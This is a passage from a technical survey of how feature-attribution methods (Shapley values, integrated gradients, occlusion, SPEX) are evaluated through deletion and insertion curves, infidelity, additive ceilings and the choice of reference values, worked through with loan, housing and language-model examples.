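| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley order) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4.5 | 8.5 |

Once feature 1 has switched, feature 2 adds only 0.5, because the full overlap is subtracted from its contribution, while feature 3 adds 1. An insertion test would therefore give a better score to an attribution that ranks feature 3 above feature 2 than to the exact Shapley values. The same reversal occurs for any interaction between −2 and −1, but it cannot occur with only two features. (The printed calculation has a wrong subscript, but its totals are right.)

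Our loan model has the same problem with a positive interaction. The best insertion order is years, income, savings, missed payments. Its area is 286, compared with 284 for the Shapley order, because income adds 12 points once years has switched and savings adds only 10. For deletion, where a smaller area is better, the best order is years, savings, missed payments, income. Its area is 238, compared with 240 for the Shapley order, because income is worth only 4 points once years is gone. Income is therefore second in the best insertion order and last in the best deletion order, while its Shapley value of 8 ranks it third.

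Many researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, and this brings back the Shapley order. On the insertion curve, a group's difference appears when its last member arrives. On the deletion curve it disappears when its first member leaves. After the subtraction, each group's difference has the weight

n + 1 − position of first member − position of last member

For a pair, this is the average of its two members' single-feature weights, so the combined score splits the interaction equally between them, as the Shapley value does. Sorting by Shapley value therefore maximizes the combined score if no interaction involves more than two features. In the loan example, the Shapley order scores 284 − 240 = 44, and the best insertion order scores 286 − 246 = 40. In the three-feature example, the Shapley order scores 2.5 and the competing order scores 2.

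This relies on both curves using the same reference values. Petsiuk and colleagues inserted features into a blurred image but deleted them by setting them to a constant, and many later tests do the same. The two curves then use different reference values, so the halves need not match.

Interactions among three or more features also break the equality. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 add 3.6 points only when all three are present, while feature 4 adds 1 point on its own. The Shapley values are 1.2 for each of the first three and 1 for the fourth. The Shapley order 1, 2, 3, 4 has a combined score of 0.6, but the order 1, 4, 2, 3 has a score of 1. Removing any one of the first three features loses all 3.6 points, so the deletion curve falls faster if feature 4 is removed second.

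*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves a more general negative result about a closely related problem, choosing a set of features that gives a high output when kept and a low output when removed. The result covers every attribution that is linear in the model's outputs, including the Shapley value. With more than three features, there are always two sets for which no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better odds than a coin toss of identifying the better set. The attribution reduces 2^n outputs to n numbers, so some differences between models must be lost. This is a worst case over all possible models, and it does not imply that Shapley rankings are usually poor. The paper also proves that these rankings solve the problem exactly for the best linear approximation to the model, fitted with a weighting that depends on the attribution method, so the rankings are only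 as good as that approximation.

### What does a random order score?

Regression outputs can rise or fall between two inputs and have no natural zero, so the raw area under the curve is hard to interpret. Hama and colleagues propose measuring the area between the curve and a straight line joining the first and last outputs. This area has the same units as the output. If the model predicts prices in dollars, dividing the area by n gives dollars per feature.

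If there are no interactions, a random order scores zero on average against this line. Otherwise it may not. In a random order, the last member of a group of size m has an average position of m(n + 1)/(m + 1). A single feature arrives halfway on average, while the last member of a pair arrives two-thirds of the way along and the last of nine arrives nine-tenths of the way along. The expected area is

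expected area = (n + 1) × sum over groups u of Δ_u / (size of u + 1)

and its expected distance from the line is

−(n + 1)/2 × sum over non-empty groups u of Δ_u × (size of u − 1) / (size of u + 1)

The average area under a random order is therefore smaller than the line's area when interactions are positive and larger when they are negative. In the three-feature example, the six areas average 10 and the line has an area of 9. The Shapley order exceeds the line by 2, but a random order exceeds it by 1 on average. In the loan example, the line has an area of 270 and a random order averages about 263. An insertion score of zero relative to the line would be worse than chance in the first example and better than chance in the second. Insertion minus deletion avoids this problem when both curves use the same end points, because the two areas have the same distribution under a random order and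 their difference averages zero.

Interactions also change the best attainable score. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two models with four on-off features, all switched on. The first model outputs 0.7 if feature 1 or feature 2 is on, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or feature 4 is on. The second adds each amount only if both features in the pair are on. The features have the same Shapley values in both models (0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15), but the highest AOPC any deletion order can achieve is 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the second. The first model's maximum is lower because removing one feature doesn't change the output while its partner remains. Even without interactions, a model that depends mostly on one feature can reach a higher AOPC than a model that spreads its weight evenly.

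Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC across models, some to argue that one kind of model is easier to explain. On the same data, one language model had an average upper limit of 0.3 and another had 0.8, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. To put models on a common scale, Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1. But for a single prediction, rescaling cannot change which of two attributions scores higher, so it does not improve the rank of the Shapley order in the three-feature example.

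### When one order is best at every size

The Shapley order can still produce the best curve when features interact. In logistic regression, the output is a probability that rises with a sum of one term per feature. The probability has interactions of every order, because the effect of a given step in the sum depends on where the step starts. Yet the feature with the largest term always raises the sum the most, whichever features have already been switched, and the probability rises whenever the sum does. Switching features from largest term to smallest therefore gives the highest possible output at every step.

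The Shapley values follow the same order, because a feature with a larger term always adds at least as much as a feature with a smaller term would in its place. Hama and colleagues conclude that the Shapley order maximizes the insertion area for logistic regression, log-linear models and naive Bayes classifiers. Integrated gradients also yields the best order for logistic regression. This method averages the model's slopes along the straight line from r to x, which takes less computation than computing Shapley values.

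*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* states that, in general, a single ranking produces the best feature set of every size only if those sets are nested, meaning that the best single feature belongs to the best pair, the best pair belongs to the best three, and so on. The paper calls this assumption arguably unrealistic for many real models, but points out that anyone who presents a single heatmap as a ranking of features implicitly makes it.

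The function X1 + 3 · X2 · X3 violates the condition when every input switches from 0 to 1. The best single input is X1, with an output of 1, and the best pair is X2 and X3, with an output of 3. No order can start with X1 and also have X2 and X3 as its first two features. The order X2, X3, X1 has the largest insertion area, 0 + 0 + 3 + 4 = 7, and is also a Shapley order, since the Shapley values are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. A greedy search that always takes the feature with the largest immediate gain starts with X1 and ends with an area of 6. Its first step is a one-at-a-time analysis from the reference, which misses the interaction between X2 and X3.

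### Housing prices and particle collisions

Hama and colleagues tested several attribution methods on two regression problems, one of which was predicting house prices in Bangalore. They kept the 1,591 of 6,207 records that had no missing values and trained a neural network on 80 per cent of these, using 38 mostly binary features.

They compared each held-out house with a real house instead of an artificial reference. From the 20 closest houses that differed from it in at least 12 features, they chose the one whose predicted price differed most. A close partner makes the mixtures of the two houses along the path less unrealistic, and a large price difference leaves more to explain.

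In Hama and colleagues' tests, Kernel SHAP had the best insertion score, measured against the straight line, and integrated gradients came second. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, and here it used 120,000 samples. On deletion, these two methods were practically tied with DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference through the network. Plain gradients did worse than a random order.

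The second problem was to predict the invariant mass produced in electron collisions recorded at CERN. Across the two data sets, Kernel SHAP did best overall, and integrated gradients did nearly as well with much less computation.

The Shapley order was the best of the available orders in practice, though it may be imperfect in theory. The test is defined by two houses, the one being explained and the reference, so it favours methods that use both over plain gradients, which use only the first. Hama and colleagues acknowledge this. They included a random order as a lower benchmark but did not search for the best possible order, so the results do not show how far Kernel SHAP fell short of it.

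### Searching for the best order

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) looks for that upper benchmark. A deletion or insertion score depends only on the order of the features, so there are at most n! different scores. The paper searches for the order that optimizes comprehensiveness or sufficiency, using a beam search that adds one feature at a time and keeps a short list of the best partial orders.

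Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, prove that finding the best deletion order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds it efficiently in every case. They instead search for a good order with simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two features and sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck. They divided photographs into 49 patches and scored each order by how high the prediction stayed when the least relevant patches were deleted first, minus how high it stayed when the most relevant were deleted first. For the classifier ResNet-18, the order found by the search scored between 31.7 and 33.8, depending on the reference value. The best of eight attribution methods scored between 16.2 and 17.4.

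To check the search, Wang and Wang also found the best set of patches separately for each size, without requiring the sets to be nested. No single order can do better than these sets. With 16 patches, the order found by the search did almost as well. For this classifier and such coarse patches, one order can apparently be nearly best at every size, so non-nested sets may matter less than the small examples suggest. The result could differ for images with thousands of separately masked pixels.

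*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reaches high scores by training a network to produce orders with a large area. Its insertion area minus deletion area averaged 0.494 over four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients, but it ranked fifth on one of the four, VGG16. Li and colleagues directly optimize their related objective for decision trees, and their method also beats Shapley-type scores on both insertion and deletion.

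These gaps may arise because the usual attributions are inaccurate, or because they accurately describe something other than the best removal order. In the three-feature example, an exact attribution scores worse than another order, so a low score doesn't prove that an attribution is inaccurate. Wang and Wang call their searched order the "principled explanation" for the deletion metric, because they argue that anyone who accepts the metric should accept the order that maximizes it. They then ask whether that order is the explanation people want. A search may also find masked images that confuse the classifier, which would raise the score without explaining the original prediction.

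### One trajectory

A path through the 38 housing features visits 39 of about 275 billion possible mixtures of two houses. Morris screening also visits few points, so the small fraction is not in itself an objection, but Morris screening relies on repeated random trajectories.

The deletion test follows a single trajectory, switching features in the order the attribution ranks them. Hama and colleagues point out that a Shapley value is a weighted sum of 2^(n−1) increments for a feature, while the area under the curve uses only one of them. The curve 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 from the three-feature example could also come from a model without interactions whose features have effects of 3, 0.5 and 1. The order 1, 2, 3 would be a ranking error for that model, but it is the correct Shapley order for the model with the interaction. The curve is the same in both cases, but a second trajectory that switched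 feature 2 first would distinguish them, because its first step would be 2 with the interaction and 0.5 without it.

Averaging over thousands of images reduces the random variation in an attribution method's mean score, but it does not solve this problem, because the same rule still chooses the path for every image. If a method consistently separates pairs of features that work together, adding images will not remove the resulting drop in its insertion score.

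Averaging the area over random orders would not help either, because the result is the same for every attribution (10 in the three-feature example). To use random trajectories, the tester has to compare each feature's increments with its score. The average of a feature's increments over all orders is its Shapley value.

Banks face the same choice when they explain why two runs of a loss forecast differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the conventional "walk", in which analysts replace the old inputs with the new ones in sequence and record each change in the forecast. The changes always add up to the full difference, but changing the order can materially change the amount assigned to each input. The paper proposes averaging over all orders.

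### Which question should the test answer?

Hama and colleagues regard the insertion area and the Shapley value as reasonable proxies for each other, with different definitions and interpretations, and do not conclude that either is wrong. The Shapley value divides a total fairly among features, whereas the area measures how quickly the output rises along one path.

This is a convincing defence of both quantities, but it weakens the usual interpretation of the test. If the area and the Shapley value measure different things, a larger area for another order does not show that Shapley scores are unfaithful. The tester first has to say what the explanation is for, much as sensitivity analysts choose a setting before they choose an index.

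The choice of starting point matters even for the loan applicant. Suppose the lender wants to name the two facts that best account for the applicant's score of 76. Starting from the average applicant, adding years in the job and income raises the score the most, from 32 to 60, while adding years and savings raises it only to 58. Starting from the actual applicant, replacing years and savings lowers the score the most, from 76 to 42, while replacing years and income lowers it only to 48. Years is on the list either way, but the second fact is income when the lender starts from the average applicant and savings when the lender starts from the actual one.

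## How much of a model's behaviour can one score per feature capture?

A deletion curve uses an attribution only to rank features, but the scores can also predict how much the output will drop when any group of features is removed. The prediction is the sum of the group's scores. Several tests check these predictions on random subsets of features. Because the attribution doesn't choose the subsets, these tests aren't limited to the single path that a deletion test follows. However, a sum of scores has no term for joint effects between features, which limits how accurate any attribution's predictions can be.

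### Forecasting the effect of random removals

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) used a deletion test on a handwritten digit to compare integrated gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by how much the output drops when that pixel alone is set to zero. Deleting occlusion's top pixels changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting those ranked highest by integrated gradients had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suspected that occlusion describes each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures the effects of pixels acting together.

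To check this systematically, they defined a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution φ has it if, for every subset S of n features,

sum of φ_i over S = f(x) − f(x with S removed)

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n becomes *completeness*, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for x and for the reference input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete.

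An attribution can satisfy the equation for every n only if the features' effects add up. Sensitivity-1 sets each score equal to the drop in output from removing that feature alone. For larger subsets, the drop from removing the features together must then equal the sum of their separate drops. Ancona and colleagues state the condition as linearity, which some of their gradient-based methods need, but occlusion would also satisfy the equation for a sum of nonlinear functions, each of a single feature.

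Exact equality is therefore impossible for most networks, so they measured correlation instead. For each n, from 1 to about 80 per cent of the features, they drew 100 random subsets of that size and correlated the two sides of the equation. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness as the same correlation for one subset size, which the tester chooses.

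Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with the mean squared error they call infidelity, partly because it is easier to optimize. They also allowed any random change *I* to the input, so a tester can add noise or use several reference values.

### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Infidelity is the squared error of a linear regression that has no constant term and forecasts the drop f(x) − f(x − I) as φ·I. The attribution that minimizes it is the ordinary least-squares solution:

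φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ × E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))]

The matrix E[I Iᵀ] records how strongly the features change together, and the formula requires it to be invertible. The result depends on the distribution of I. Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar attributions each minimize infidelity for a particular kind of change, once the slopes φ* are multiplied by the size of the change where necessary:

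| Random change | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time goes to zero | Occlusion |
| One feature at a time takes a tiny step | Gradient |
| All features go to their reference values together | Any complete attribution |
| Random subsets go to zero, with a weight for each subset proportional to 1 / (number of subsets of size s × s × (d − s)) | Shapley values |

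In the last row, s is the number of features in the subset and d is the total number. Yeh and colleagues use these results to unify existing methods and design new ones. The results are also a reason for caution when comparing methods. If occlusion beats Shapley values on infidelity, that may be because the tester mostly removed features one at a time.

In the loan example, the Shapley values had an infidelity of 10.7 over the six pairs of features. The least-squares solution adds 1.33 points to every score and reduces infidelity to 3.6. No list of four scores can reduce it further, because the remaining error comes from the interaction between income and years in the job.

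### A ceiling on the correlation

The functional ANOVA gives the exact limit when the tester keeps or removes each feature independently. Let z be the mask, let g(z) be the model's output under that mask, and let p_i be the probability of keeping feature i. Because z_i has only two possible values, any function of z_i alone is a straight line. The first-order components of g are therefore

g_i(z_i) = β_i × (z_i − p_i), where β_i = E[g | z_i = 1] − E[g | z_i = 0]

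An additive forecast has the form c + sum of φ_i × z_i. It contains no products of different z's, so it is uncorrelated with every interaction component of g. Its mean squared error splits into two parts:

error = (variance of all interactions) + (error in forecasting the constant and first-order components)

The scores affect only the second part, which vanishes when φ_i = β_i and c has the right value. The best additive forecast thus explains all the first-order variance and nothing else:

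highest possible squared correlation = sum of Var(g_i) / Var(g) = sum of the first-order indices S_i

The squared correlation is the same whether the scores are used to predict the model's outputs or the drops in output. With fair-coin masks, which keep each feature with probability 1/2, the ceiling on the squared correlation for the loan model is 150/154, or about 0.97.

Other models have much lower ceilings. Suppose the output is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Over the four equally likely masks, the mean is 1/4 and the variance is 3/16. Keeping feature 1 raises the average output from 0 to 1/2, so β_1 = 1/2 and feature 1's component has variance (1/2)² × 1/4 = 1/16. Feature 2 contributes the same amount. The ceiling is (1/16 + 1/16) / (3/16) = 2/3.

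Now suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of the two features is present, and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1/2 whether feature 1 is present or absent, and the same holds for feature 2. Both first-order indices are therefore 0, and so is the ceiling. Every attribution has zero correlation with this model's behaviour, even though the output depends only on these two features.

When the output requires n features together, the ceiling with fair-coin masks is n / (2^n − 1), which is 0.43 for three features and 0.16 for five. If the tester instead keeps each feature with probability p, the ceiling for two jointly necessary features is 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.95 at p = 0.9 and 0.18 at p = 0.1. At p = 0.9, most masks that remove either feature remove only one, so their joint effect rarely shows.

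A low score may therefore reflect interactions in the model rather than a poor attribution. A squared correlation of 0.6 is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 0.67, but it indicates a fault in the attribution if the ceiling is 0.97. Two attributions of the same prediction have the same ceiling when they are tested with the same masks, so their scores can be compared fairly. The ceiling can differ across models or datasets, so a higher score there may reflect a more additive model rather than a more faithful attribution.

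With independent masks, infidelity likewise cannot fall below the variance of the interactions, which is 4 in the loan model with fair-coin masks. The actual minimum is 4.8, because the forecast has no constant term and must be 0 when nothing is removed.

### Banzhaf values

With fair-coin masks, β_i is the feature's Banzhaf value, which is its average added contribution over all masks of the other features, weighted equally. The Shapley value averages over all orders of adding features, which weights each subset size equally instead of each subset. In an interaction among t features, each member receives 1/2^(t−1) of the group's anchored difference under the Banzhaf value and 1/t under the Shapley value.

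Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each feature in a pair half of the pair's interaction, so the Shapley values in the loan example are also Banzhaf values and reach the ceiling of 0.97. The two methods can differ for larger groups. In the previous section's example, three features add 3.6 points only when all are present, and a fourth adds 1 point on its own. The Shapley values are 1.2 for each of the three and 1 for the fourth, which ranks last. The Banzhaf values are 0.9 for each of the three and 1 for the fourth, which ranks first.

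A fair-coin test hardly distinguishes these rankings. The Banzhaf values reach the ceiling of 0.514, and the Shapley values score 0.507. Both attributions miss almost half the variance. With only 100 masks, a tester could easily find them in the wrong order.

### Subsets of a fixed size

Sensitivity-n and Bhatt and colleagues' correlation use subsets of a fixed size, so features are not removed independently. If the tester removes exactly two of four features, knowing that one is gone makes it less likely that another is. First-order indices then cannot be meaningfully added. Suppose the output depends only on feature 1. Its index is 1, but each of the other three features has an index of 1/9, because its presence or absence gives some information about whether feature 1 is present. The total is 4/3, but a squared correlation cannot exceed 1.

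For a fixed subset size, the ceiling is instead the R² (share of variance explained) of an ordinary regression of the output on the mask variables, fitted over all subsets of that size. In the loan example, the ceiling is 0.92 for pairs and 0.97 for fair-coin masks. If two features matter only together and two others are irrelevant, the ceiling is 0.6 when the tester removes two features at a time.

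With subsets of size 1, the ceiling is always 1, because occlusion reproduces every single-feature drop exactly. The test is then a one-at-a-time analysis and cannot detect interactions. For the model that outputs 1 only when exactly one of two features is present, occlusion gives each feature a score of −1, since removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1. Adding the scores gives a predicted rise of 2 when both features are removed, but the output stays at 0.

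In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, occlusion's correlation was highest at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients for effects that involve many features.

When all subsets are the same size, adding a constant to every score also leaves the correlation unchanged, because every sum shifts by the same amount. For example, subtracting 20 from each of the loan scores turns 8, 10, 20 and 6 into −12, −10, 0 and −14. A high correlation at one subset size therefore does not confirm that the signs are right. Ancona and colleagues inferred from their correlations that the signs were right, though they had better evidence from a deletion test, in which removing features with negative scores raised the output.

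### Pure, partial and full effects

If features interact, a single score per feature has to include none, some or all of their joint effects. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2025) classifies attribution methods by this choice. A feature's *pure* effect is what it adds when every other feature is absent. Its *full* effect is what the output loses when only that feature is removed, which includes every interaction involving it. Its *partial* effect is the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

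The same classification covers sensitivity indices if the analyst measures output variance instead of one prediction:

| Effect | One prediction | Income in the loan example | Output variance | X2 in X1 + 3 · X2 · X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Feature added to the reference input | 4 | First-order index | 0 |
| Partial | Shapley value | 8 | Shapley effect | 0.375 |
| Full | Occlusion | 12 | Total index | 0.75 |

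The other main choice in the framework is how to fill in absent features. They can take fixed reference values, values drawn independently of the remaining features, or values drawn conditional on them. Each option produces its own functional ANOVA. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a single prediction all three kinds of effect are weighted sums of the ANOVA components at that input, so methods that look unrelated may differ only in their weights.

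The choice of effect can change a score's sign. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive. The word interacted positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable", which makes sense because it signals a turn away from the criticism. All three scores are accurate, yet the full effect would do better on a test that removes single words from the sentence, and the pure effect would do better on one that adds single words to an empty sentence.

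### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a different use of scores. They wanted to know whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the model responds to small changes in that feature. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. *Linear* here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that the method would give its function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley-value methods, meet both requirements.
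- The feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than the neighbourhood of interest. The reference distribution puts some probability inside that interval but outside the neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour within the neighbourhood, it contains every model that behaves that way there and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviour.

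Under these conditions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. A user who relies on the scores to decide between two local behaviours then faces a strict limit. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user recognizes it, and let specificity be the same for the second behaviour. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

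A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1.

Suppose two lenders' models each treat income separately from the other features. In the first model, the credit score rises steadily by 8 points as income goes from 40 to 60, and keeps rising after that. In the second, it rises by 12 points as income goes from 40 to 55, then falls by 4 points between 55 and 60, and keeps falling. With a reference income of 40, income gets an attribution of 8 in both models for an applicant who earns 60. But a pay rise would increase that applicant's score with the first lender and reduce it with the second.

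Neither model contains an interaction involving income, so this limit comes from curvature between the reference value and the applicant's value, unlike the additive ceiling, which comes from interactions. An attribution can perfectly predict the model's output under every mask and still be useless for predicting the effect of a small change.

The theorem applies to SHAP and integrated gradients because they satisfy both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes.

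Enouen and Liu (2025) conclude in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP can answer any question about a model without interactions, which seems to contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' result. Both results can hold because Enouen and Liu treat a feature's Shapley value as a function over all inputs, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' user sees the scores for only one applicant. Someone who could see the income attribution at every income would notice that the second lender's curve turns down.

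As a practical check, Enouen and Liu propose training an additive model on the same data and being wary of SHAP if the additive model cannot match the original model's accuracy. The accuracy gap was large on a bird-classification task. However, the check applies to the whole population, and a model with strong interactions overall may still be nearly additive over the masks of one input.

The impossibility theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it does not show how often scores mislead in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict how the output would respond to changes within 10 per cent of a feature's range. They predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They counted it as unusually sensitive if it varied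 more than in 80 per cent of comparison cases. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

Some of the failures on the first of these tasks may be due to how the scores were interpreted. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a feature would help if its score exceeded a threshold, a rule they say matches published practice. In a linear model, the SHAP score is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. A feature below its mean therefore gets a negative score even if raising it would help, so the rule can fail on a model whose weights the user could recover exactly. Integrated gradients has the same problem when the reference is the mean, but not when the reference is the feature's lowest value. The lowest value generally gave better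 results in the experiments.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect a 1 per cent effect of a ten-pixel watermark on an output with over 90 per cent probability, provided the output changes no faster than the pixels do. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

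### How strong are interactions in language models?

Interaction attributions raise the additive ceiling by scoring groups of features as well as single ones. Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, for example, fit scores for all groups up to a chosen size. With fair-coin masks, adding scores for pairs raises the ceiling by the pairs' share of the variance, which brings it to 1 in both two-feature examples. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature fails even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed.

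Scoring groups of features is difficult because there are so many. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few matter. It chooses masks in a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, so that an algorithm can identify the important groups from the model's outputs. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although removing "never" alone makes the sentence negative. SPEX identifies the two words as a pair.

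Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the R² of each method's predictions of the model's output over 10,000 random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods with one score per feature. SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced that number about tenfold by first fitting decision trees to the masked outputs. Its predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than additive ones, on average across film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images.

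The additive model that ProxySPEX was compared with was the lasso, a linear regression that drops features with little effect. With more masks, the lasso's R² levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving, as we would expect if the lasso was close to the highest R² an additive model can reach. R² cannot exceed 1, so if the reported gains are relative, a 15 per cent gain means that the lasso's R² was at most about 0.87, and a 25 per cent gain means that it was at most 0.8.

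Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP did much worse than the lasso in Kang and colleagues' tests, with R² below 0. Even exact Shapley values can give a negative R². Suppose the output is 1 only if three features are all present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values predict 1/3 with one feature present and 2/3 with two, but the true output is 0 in both cases. Over fair-coin masks, their R² is −0.9, although their squared correlation is at the ceiling of 0.43. The scores have the right proportions but the wrong scale for these masks, so a negative R² does not prove that the software computed the Shapley values badly.

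Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until the fitted functions explained over 90 per cent of the variance, and found that the interactions in those functions were mostly hierarchical. When a group of features was among the most important, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by removing one member were important too. A model that needs both of two features fits this pattern, because each feature also has a first-order effect, but a model that needs exactly one of them does not. Ceilings near zero may therefore be rare in language models, though the evidence comes from a small sample of inputs from two tasks.

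Interactions also appear inside models. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features and switched off random subsets while the model answered history questions. Interactions accounted for a markedly larger share of the variance in the deeper layers. The model retained more accuracy when they used these results, rather than the lasso, to choose which heads to keep.

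### When additive scores work well

*ContextCite* (2024), by contrast, gives evidence that one score per feature can predict the effects of removing features well. It attributes a language model's response to sources in the context, such as individual sentences. As *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure, the analyst removes random sets of sources, records the change in the response's probability on a logit (log-odds) scale, and fits a lasso whose coefficients are the attribution scores. When Llama-3-8B summarised news and answered factual questions, a linear model fitted to a small number of removals was enough to predict the effects of further removals.

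This set-up favours additivity in several ways. If a statement depends on only one source, the output is a function of one mask variable and the ceiling is 1. Removing whole sentences also hides interactions between words in the same sentence, such as "never" and "fails", because they are always removed together. Finally, if each source multiplies the odds of the response by some factor, the effects add up exactly on a log-odds scale.

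Even when the features are large units of text, their effects may not be additive. HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets Kang and colleagues used, contains questions that require facts from several articles. The features were again whole sentences, but including interactions still improved the forecasts. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX identified the three that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer, and scored them as a group.

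For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches instead of scattered pixels, arguing that removing scattered pixels destroys little information because the neighbouring pixels remain. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) developed a version of sensitivity-n that removes whole segments of an image, and found that it gave less noisy results on large images. Removing larger units changes the masked model and therefore its ceiling, so correlations for segments and pixels are not comparable.

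How much one score per feature can capture depends on the model as well as the units. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to classify IMDB film reviews, and every attribution method they tried reached the maximum correlation at almost every subset size. The network apparently treated each word independently of its context. Butler and colleagues also used IMDB reviews, but with DistilBERT, a deeper language model, and including interactions improved the forecasts.

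## How much does the verdict depend on what replaces a removed feature?

Changing the reference value that replaces a removed feature can reverse a faithfulness test's verdict on the same attribution. Sensitivity analysts face a similar problem because an input's importance depends on its distribution as well as on the model. The first property Saltelli and colleagues want in a sensitivity measure is that it reflects the range and shape of an input's distribution.

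### Wider ranges, greater importance

For a linear model with independent inputs, f = w_1 · X_1 + w_2 · X_2 + …, the variances of the separate terms add up. The share of the output variance due to input i is therefore

share of input i = w_i² × Var(X_i) / Var(f)

This is the square of what Iooss and Lemaître call the standardized regression coefficient. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1. If both inputs are uniformly distributed over ranges of equal width, the first accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. If the second input's range becomes four times as wide, the first accounts for only 36 per cent, although the weights haven't changed.

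An analyst therefore has to justify the ranges, which is often difficult. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, observe that much of the research on global sensitivity analysis takes the input distribution as given, even though earlier work had found that changing it can change how the Sobol' indices rank the inputs. They test an index's robustness by finding the small change in the distribution that would alter it the most, then recalculating the index by reweighting the existing model runs, which avoids new ones.

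A more thorough approach treats the distributions themselves as uncertain. *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes an outer loop that draws candidate distributions and an inner loop that runs a sensitivity analysis for each. *New statistical methodology for second level global sensitivity analysis* (2019) uses the results to separate the distributions that change the conclusions from those that can safely stay at a default.

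Saltelli and colleagues, citing the econometrician Edward Leamer, also warn that modellers may deliberately "massage" the input uncertainties until the output looks acceptable. An auditor should therefore check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges.

### Reversing a deletion test

With the same weights, 3 and 1, and input values of 0.1 and 2, the output is 2.3. Replacing the first feature with a reference value of zero lowers the output by 0.3, and replacing the second lowers it by 2, so the second feature matters more. If the tester instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one feature at a time, the output's standard deviation is 3 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so the first matters more.

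Both results follow from the variance formula. If a fair-coin mask switches feature i between its own value x_i and a reference value r_i, the feature has variance (x_i − r_i)²/4 and contributes w_i² times that to the output variance. The distance between x_i and r_i therefore serves as the input's range. With a zero reference, the second feature's range is twenty times as wide as the first's. With noise, the ranges are equal, so the contributions differ only because of the weights.

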